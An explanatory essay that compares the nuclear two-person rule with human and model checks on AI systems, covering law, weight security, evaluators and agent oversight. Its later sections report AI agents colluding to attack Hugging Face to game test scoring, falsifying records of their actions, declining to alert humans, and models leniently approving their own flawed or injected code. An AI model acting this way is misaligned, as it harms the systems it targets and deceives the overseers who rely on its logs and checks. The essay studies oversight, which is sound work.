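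Reviews of the wider research agree mainly that the evidence is limited. For *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) searched five databases and found 13 studies. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) notes that only two were randomized controlled trials. A NursingCenter summary (2019) reports that seven of the 13 tested whether double-checking was associated with fewer errors, and only three distinguished independent checks from other kinds. Two of the three studies that the reviewers rated good found a benefit. One of those two found that two people were better than one at noticing a wrong vial.

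*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a more recent review, cites the review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking does not work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, replied that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. The institute's position fits the evidence better, because Koyama and colleagues found too little good evidence to decide whether double-checking works, and hardly anyone had tested truly independent checks.

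Some of the smaller studies could not have settled whether a second check prevents errors. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let one nurse check drugs that had previously needed two. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, but these numbers are too small to rule out a large change in either direction. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of errors in public and private hospitals, linked double-checking to lower odds of harm. But it started from errors that had already happened, so it cannot show how many a second person prevented.

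People also do much less than a checking procedure requires. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps, and only 55 percent noticed that the drug was wrong. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists the reasons nurses skip checks: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, no available colleague, and a belief that the risk is low. The handlers at Minot also believed the risk was low, because they thought their missiles were inert.

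The hospital results apply to honest mistakes by busy people, not to sabotage, which a second person may deter just by being in the room. The Air Force also requires more of its second technician, who has to watch the whole job rather than only confirm a result at the end. But a nuclear technician may go years without seeing a serious error, which makes it harder to stay alert.

### Which errors a second person can catch

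| Error | Can a second person catch it? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| A lone rogue | Usually, if he is present and willing to act | Screening, locks |
| A slip | Often, if there is time and he looks for himself | Equipment that tolerates slips |
| Shared training in a wrong method | Rarely | A checker trained elsewhere |
| Shared false information | Rarely | A separate source of information |
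| Collusion | No, if he is part of it | Codes or keys held by others |
| Obedience to a bad order | No, if the order is genuine | A check on the person giving it |

The two-person rule works best against one person acting maliciously alone. That person has to deceive, persuade or overpower a colleague, and whatever made the first person malicious is unlikely to also make the colleague fail.

A second person can stop a technician who is about to plug a cable into the wrong port, but other slips happen too quickly to stop. In September 1980, a repairman in a Titan II silo at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. As Weaver recounts, it fell about 70 feet, bounced and pierced a fuel tank. Fuel vapor exploded eight and a half hours later and killed one person, though the warhead survived intact. A colleague beside the repairman could have reported the accident but not caught the socket.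 Only a different design or tool could have kept it from falling onto the missile.

If both people have learned a wrong method, the second will enforce it, as Minuteman crews did when they checked that their code wheels showed zeros. Two people who share false information can also make the same mistake, but the second can help if he sees something the first does not, as Arkhipov apparently did on the Soviet submarine B-59.

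Collusion defeats the rule because the second person helps the first instead of stopping them. A third person can help, and Bunn reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guards used a three-man rule. Suppose one person in 10,000 is dangerous and can win over any given colleague one time in 100 (both invented figures). Since any member may be the dangerous one, about two pairs in a million would fail, compared with about three groups of three in 100 million. The gain depends on colleagues deciding separately. If two friends have already agreed, the third person faces a majority, and if all three are friends, the third may not resist. A third person also gives almost no protection against a faulty manual that all three have read.

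The two-person rule does not catch a bad order, because both officers are trained to carry it out. Major Hering's case suggested that a crew is also poorly placed to judge the order for itself.

### What a clean record proves

As far as anyone knows, no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authorization. Rowan quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who put the possibility of a missile launch without the president's authority "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". Former defense secretaries McNamara and William Perry emphasized luck instead.

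The length of the record limits what it can show. The two-person rule was in force by October 1961, so about 65 years have passed without an unauthorized detonation. If the risk had been the same each year, the chance of 65 clean years would be:

- 94 percent at an annual risk of one in 1,000;
- 52 percent at one in 100;
- 4 percent at one in 20.

By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out an annual risk above about 4.5 percent. But it is consistent with both an excellent system and one with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, which would more likely than not fail within a century.

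Counting weapons instead of years still cannot show that the risk meets the Pentagon's standard. If a country had built 70,000 weapons and retired them all without an accidental detonation, that would show only that the risk was probably below one in 23,000 per weapon. The Pentagon's standard since 1968 for ordinary storage and handling is one in a billion. According to Weaver, Sandia's safety engineers concluded at about the time the Pentagon adopted that standard that too few weapons had been in accidents for past survival to be much of a guide to the next accident. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the *Challenger* accident that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette "is little comfort for the next".

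Even if the true risk is very low, the record does not show which safeguard is responsible. For most of these years, the United States used the two-person rule alongside personnel screening, and many weapons also had code locks. Rowan knows of no close call involving an unauthorized launch, although B-59 arguably was one. If she is right, there is no known case of the rule stopping someone about to launch a missile. The rule could deter people so well that nobody tries, or it could be that hardly anyone has ever wanted to.

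The military may also have missed some close calls. In 2008 a maintenance crew checking a faulty sensor in a Minuteman silo in Wyoming discovered that a fire had burned there unnoticed five days earlier and destroyed cables leading to the missile.

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan wrote that the organizations controlling American nuclear forces in the Cold War had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone "should have reasonably expected" (quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). He blamed the problems he found on the inherent limits of organizations, not on incompetence.

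Tests can measure how well a check works much faster than waiting for disasters. Bunn proposed learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites, though the guards know when an exercise is on and are unlikely to shirk during it. Surprise tests avoid some of that problem. If a unit secretly planted a wrong label in 300 handovers and its crews missed three, it could conclude that they miss roughly 0.2 to 3 percent of such errors. It could then compare pairs who check independently with pairs who talk first, and measure how much talking reduces the benefit of a second person.

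## Two-person approval and outside checks in AI law and AI laboratories

The European Union's AI Act contains a two-person rule for one narrow use of artificial intelligence (AI), remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines such a system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database.

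### Two people to confirm a match

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood on July 27, 2026, bars an organization from acting on an AI system's identification of a person until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

The European rule is meant to prevent a single operator from accepting a false match. The same article requires that human overseers be able to stop a high-risk system, disregard its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine reports. Like the Air Force's rule for its two technicians, the European rule requires training and competence. It also requires that reviewers have authority, presumably because a reviewer who spots a mistake but cannot reject the match is of little use.

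How much the second reviewer helps depends largely on how "separately" is interpreted. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer would wrongly accept ten of them. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only about one. If half of each reviewer's mistakes had a common cause, such as a blurred photograph that both used, both would accept about five. The article does not require the second reviewer to work without knowing the first one's verdict, or to look at a different image. In the children's hospital study, a second nurse who had already heard her colleague's answer did no better than a nurse working alone.

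The definition of "remote" excludes some systems. One of the European Commission's examples of a remote system compares a person in security-camera footage with pictures from the internet. The Commission does not count face recognition that looks for banned fans at a stadium entrance as remote, because people there actively step in front of the camera. If that system mistakes a fan for someone else, this rule does not give the fan a right to a second reviewer.

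The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies only where European or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so governments may waive the second person where a mistake would do the most harm.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, amended the AI Act. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for this group of high-risk systems, which includes biometrics, is December 2, 2027.

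This rule will be the easiest in this section to verify, because Article 12 of the act requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result, and national market surveillance authorities can inspect high-risk systems. The logs will show whether two people confirmed a match, but not whether the second one looked carefully. People can sign off without checking, as the crew chief at Minot did when he signed for six nuclear warheads.

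### Access to model weights

AI companies use a second person to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behavior. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommended two-party control to other developers in a July 2023 post. Under this system nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must give a reason and get a colleague's approval for a limited time. In 2024 RAND, where Iklé had written his memorandum on accidental detonation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorted protective measures into five levels by how capable an attacker each level should stop. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it required two-party authorization for access to the weights of its most capable model.

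The measure is meant to stop a lone insider, or an outsider who has stolen one employee's password. Under the nuclear rule, a second technician watches the work at the aircraft, whereas the second engineer approves a request and may see nothing of what follows. If the stated reason is plausible, the approver has little basis for judging the request. The approver's role is closer to that of an officer who releases a nuclear lock code.

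Theft of model weights is also harder to notice than theft of a warhead, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A hypothetical one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but about nine days if the company capped the rate at a hundredth of that. The cap gives someone time to notice the theft, even if both people who approved the access are involved.

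Anthropic's 2025 standard left a gap around collusion because it put sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state out of scope. The company also described its own controls when it announced the standard, so outsiders could learn which controls existed but not how often employees got around them.

Companies also vet staff, partly to make collusion less likely. In June 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened the screening of employees and recruits because they feared Chinese espionage. Screening is least reliable at finding deliberate spies, as the Walker case in the Navy showed. The Pentagon publishes its grounds for removing someone from nuclear duty and has a second officer review each removal. A private employer can set its own grounds, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its screening catches spies or mostly excludes people with foreign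 relatives.

### Evaluators who answer to someone else

Two employees of one company may both want its next model to succeed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match this.

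Such evaluators look for errors that colleagues share, such as believing a model is safe because everyone has worked hard to make it safe. The nearest nuclear parallel is the Atomic Energy Commission's custodian at a bomber base in 1955, who had a different employer from the crews and could stop an act as well as report it. An evaluator who may only report has less power, though publishing a warning can still embarrass a company into waiting.

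The custodian's independence lasted about 17 months, until military officers took over the job. An evaluator could also lose his independence if the company can choose, pay or dismiss him. He depends on the company for access, as the Americans at the Jupiter sites depended on their hosts. If he sees only the test results the company selects, he could be misled, as the Defense Science Board was about the Air Force's nuclear units before the cheating at Malmstrom was discovered.

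Both promises are voluntary, and each company can withdraw its own. The public would learn mainly from the evaluators whether the companies had kept their promises, which is a good reason to let evaluators speak without the company's permission.

An evaluator may have no say in whether a model is released. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI with a president who has sole authority over nuclear weapons, because in each case one person makes a decision that could harm millions. The article acknowledges that the comparison is loose. Missiles can kill vast numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, through people who misuse it. A company therefore has far more time than a president to ask for a second opinion.

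### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have made promises about AI in nuclear command, where it is already used. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a July speech by the group's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was referring to the analysis of large streams of data, not to launching weapons.

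The United States first made such a promise in one sentence of its 2022 review of nuclear policy. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast, the former State Department official Chris McGuire recalled that when he first suggested ruling out AI for nuclear decisions, in mid-2021, Pentagon staff found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that. Britain and France adopted versions of the sentence later in 2022. More promises followed, but they differ in what they cover.

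| Commitment | What it reserves for people | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Policy document |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching sentences in two accounts of a meeting |
| United States, 2024 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a law |
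| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Control and oversight of nuclear command, so that no system starts a decision on use by itself | Resolution urging states to adopt such policies |
| Russia, May 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment | National report to a treaty conference |

Every commitment in the table is meant to prevent a machine from launching a weapon without human involvement, which would be a new kind of unauthorized use. Only the first clearly addresses the older danger of a mistaken launch, because it covers the information on which a president acts. The United States repeated that commitment in its report to the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government could keep the 2024 promise by President Biden and President Xi Jinping and still let software alone determine what the president saw on his screen.

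Lin, a Stanford specialist in security and technology, divides nuclear command into functions in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for a November 2025 conference. These include monitoring the situation around the clock, planning, making the decision, carrying it out, and keeping control of the forces. Many nations have committed in some form to keeping a human "in the loop", but Lin asks what the phrase means. An officer who examines the radar data himself is in the loop, and under a loose definition so is one who presses "accept" on a summary.

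McGuire opposes excluding AI entirely from nuclear command. He expects it to help greatly with warning and detection, and wants to reserve only the decision itself for the president. His view is plausible. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or recognize a faulty sensor. A program that recognizes faults might have found the failed chip of June 1980 sooner than the officers did.

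But AI could also remove a safeguard that worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers found the errors by checking what the satellites and radars were reporting. If one program combined those reports into a single assessment, an error in the program would affect all of them, and an officer who saw only the assessment would have nothing to compare it with. Keeping the separate reports available would preserve the independent check.

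Agahi also doubts that software can judge whether a launch is a real threat, because this depends on the political situation. She warns against relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them, citing an American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people in February 2026. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) cites another case from that war, reported by CNN in September, in which AI gave false intelligence about a Chinese ship. He observes that people who want a human in the loop are usually thinking of someone like Petrov. But Petrov distrusted a new system and knew that an attack with five missiles made little sense. An officer who has seen a program give correct answers for years has less reason to doubt it.

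In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue more broadly that current AI is dangerous enough because it can amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots, overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and speed up escalation. If they are right, a president could start a war by mistake without anyone breaking a pledge in the table, except possibly the first.

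### How anyone could check

No outside body verifies any of these pledges. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the 2024 statement an agreement, although he considered it a win that the same sentence appeared in two accounts. For it to become a real agreement, he said, each side would have to understand how the other is building AI into its forces, which both keep secret. Three weeks after the 2024 meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that governments had to go further than such affirmations. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

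In his speech, Kimball proposed that early-warning software stay physically disconnected from launch authority and that governments not use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans. He also wanted nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools in their command systems to a standing group of government experts.

These ideas vary in how far anyone could check them. Reports are the easiest to obtain but also the easiest to falsify. An inspector could confirm that a cable is missing, while "human control" is a matter of interpretation. But no government is likely to show a rival the inside of its command system, and nobody can count software from a distance. Kimball himself notes that a freeze on missile launchers would be easier to verify, since each side can count them from a distance with its own intelligence.

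Domestic inspection is more realistic. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited bases in Europe and learned how weak American custody of nuclear weapons was there. Legislators with clearances could examine AI in nuclear command the same way, and ask an officer to show them what he sees when the software is wrong. These visits would not reassure Beijing or Moscow, but Congress would learn whether its 2024 policy has any effect.

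Some campaigners want to add a person at the top instead. A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, asks every nuclear-armed state to adopt a "two-person rule" for any decision to use nuclear force, citing human fallibility. This appears to be the 2025 Chicago declaration, which European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* describes as more specific about human control than the one another assembly adopted in Rome in July 2026.

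A second leader could stop a reckless first one, but would probably make the same mistake if both saw the same false warning. The laureates also asked for more time to judge whether information is reliable, which would help more against a false warning.

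## How well people and models can check the work of AI systems

The AI Act and the pledges on nuclear command both rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. The nuclear services deliberately made that kind of checking possible. A missile crew almost never receives a launch order, and two technicians may spend hours on one aircraft. The second technician knows the task and can see the work, and a colleague who asked him to help with a crime would take a great risk. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step and runs commands, rarely work under such conditions. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where companies use agents heavily and keep records of who checked what.

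### Approving hundreds of actions

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. A developer might answer dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

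Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The users' settings are stronger evidence. About half of those who ran the program from a command line had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

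Anthropic also ran an experiment through a research vendor. The vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They refused about 17 percent of such commands early in a session but about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more requests.

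The testers may have cared less about a stranger's test environment than about their own files, so developers at work may do better. The decline within a session could also come partly from hasty testers reaching 50 requests more often than careful ones, but the rate was low from the start.

People who review finished code face a similarly large volume of work. Programmers submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month.

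By then it handled about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

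Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the percentages understate the growth in pull requests without human review. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by April 2026, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. As the share with human review fell, the share examined by AI reviewers rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent.

Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. The silent approvals may also never have caught much.

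Records from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, also show limited review of AI-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record. AI agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects that develop AI itself. Human reviewers looked at AI-written changes less often than at others, typically by eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active accounts probably caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

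### Judging what the machine did

Fatigue cannot fully explain Anthropic's result, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some probably did not read it, and others may have read it without understanding what it would do. Similarly, a guard with no technical training can watch someone work on an open weapon without understanding what they are doing.

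People seem to check requests better when they can understand them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of single commands. Plans are written in ordinary language and come up less often, and users usually have opinions about them. Many of these rejections are presumably about taste or misunderstood instructions rather than danger, so the figure shows that people are paying attention but not that they would spot a harmful plan.

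Experts also defer to machines when there is too much to read. In July and August 2026, two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a single million-token transcript, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them.

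METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes errors by the AI agents that did most of the reading for its investigators. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarized an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but the agents had produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and in practice the investigators had to defer to it.

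They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and that nobody could have done the investigation in six days without AI.

### Models that make the same mistakes

If people cannot keep up, a second model can check the first. How much that helps depends on how often the two fail together.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

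Using a model from another company to check an AI system's work helps only a little. Two models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often than other pairs, but after allowing for accuracy the difference was only about two percentage points in the smaller set and seven in the larger. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links these shared failures to how the models were made, which suggests that a good checker needs to be made differently, not just by a different company.

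Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google predicted the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts cuts the variance of the error by two-thirds if their errors are independent, by about half if the correlation is 0.2, and by only 15 percent if it is 0.77.

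Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. All 15 were wrong on 1.6 percent of questions, or about one in 60. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000. Badly written questions may explain some of the shared failures, but a second checker has to cope with those too.

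At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote often discarded a correct minority. A veto would let that minority affect the outcome. In a Minuteman squadron, two centers had to vote for a launch, but a single center could delay it by objecting. A company could likewise let any one of several models halt a risky action until a person reviewed it. This would cause many false alarms, since at least one of 15 models will often object.

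Better models can make the work safer overall while leaving the checker to catch a smaller share of the mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model and its checker each err in 10 percent of tasks and share 40 percent of their errors. By the formula for shared failures, both err in about 4.4 percent of tasks, so the checker removes more than half of the model's mistakes. If each improves to an error rate of 2 percent but they share 70 percent of their errors, both err in only 1.4 percent of tasks, but the checker removes less than a third of the model's mistakes.

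Exam questions are an imperfect guide because they test what a model knows, not whether it would stop another model's harmful action. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of code and of actions such as forwarding a confidential document. Each model saw the same action both as new material in a fresh conversation and as something it had apparently just done itself.

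The models were more lenient in the second case. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. In another, a model scored a correct piece of code above a faulty one 99 percent of the time when it rated the code in a fresh conversation, but 89 percent of the time when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help.

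The effect depended on where the code appeared in the conversation, and telling a model outright that it had written the code made little difference. The effect was strongest when the model really had written the code, so a developer who tests a checking model only on other models' work will overrate it. The nurse who has already heard her colleague's answer has a similar weakness, but a developer can easily remedy the model's by starting a new conversation for every check.

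### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack shows how easily agents can end up working together. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them apart. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could get credit for tasks they could not solve.

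More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. For nuclear weapons, one in a hundred seemed a high estimate of the share of colleagues a dangerous person could win over. Technicians' motives vary and they risk prison, whereas about 95 percent of the attacking agents were copies of one research model, all under the same pressure to finish a test.

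Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued, citing the impossible task and "peers doing it". METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to report.

The agents did sometimes restrain one another. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. Another agent, deeply involved in the attack, vetoed the email as a form of manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea.

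The incident shows that agents with a way to communicate can form a group, and that the group's approval can take the place of a human's. It does not show how often a model appointed as a checker would cover for another, because nobody had assigned these agents to check each other. The concern that one model might cover for another also applies to the investigation, because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol as its analyst, and about 5 percent of the attackers were copies of that model. The investigators did not catch the analyst lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

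Some agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators found this in at least 96 transcripts, always in small and obvious tests. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than human readers, but a falsified record can also mislead an investigator.

### The case for machine checkers

An automatic checker does not need to be very good to outperform the people in these studies. In Anthropic's experiment, one blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. It did as well late in a session as early, since a program does not get bored. It can also examine every action, which no reviewer at He and colleagues' company could have done. In August 2026, Anthropic made this checker the default for several groups of Claude Code users, in place of most permission requests.

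The human testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so adding a person to the checker would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

Evidence from real use also favors the automatic checker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic checker. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when its agents can work without interruption.

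A deliberate attacker is harder to stop than a careless agent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker with synthetic attacks. The checker missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. At 7 percent, an attacker making ten different attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts were independent. Anthropic limits repeated attempts by returning to human approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. With only three attempts, the attacker's chance of getting at least one through would be about one in five.

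Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers' results cast doubt on that advice, unless those reviews work very differently from the requests in the experiment.

### Which checks the evidence favors

Machines are better suited to screening every action, and people to making a few decisions that they have time to understand. Anthropic's automatic checker targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Within the company, it stopped an agent about to shut down processes on roughly 2,000 computing units. Such actions are rare enough for a developer to examine each one, and some should be blocked in a way that the agent cannot bypass. For instance, the checker never approves sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party, so the user has to send them personally or switch the checker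 off.

None of these studies tested a reviewer who sees only two or three important requests a day, each with an explanation of what the action would change. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that such a reviewer would do better than 13.6 percent, but a company should measure this. Swapping a command, as in Anthropic's experiment, is a good way to do so because a company can plant a swapped command among its own staff's requests without running anything dangerous.

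Requiring AI agents to request approval also can't stop an agent that doesn't ask, just as the American custodian beside an allied aircraft could object to a takeoff but not prevent it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never asked for approval. An approval requirement for outside access works only if the network itself blocks unapproved connections.

A checker needs information that the agent being checked did not supply. A model doing the checking needs a fresh conversation and the actual changes to the files instead of the agent's summary. Records of what agents do should be kept where no agent can edit them. The Air Force similarly bars the people who store tamper seals from installing them. When several models check each other's work, their developers should choose models that fail in different ways and keep them from exchanging messages.

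An outside party needs the power to stop an agent as well as to study it. Most of the attacking agents stopped early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and on July 13 Hugging Face shut out those still active. It could do this without OpenAI's permission because it controlled its own systems.

METR's investigators had much less power and arrived more than two weeks later. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, and it acknowledged that it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or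 at least review the findings. That would help people understand an attack after it happened, but an evaluator inside the company would need his own switch to interrupt one.
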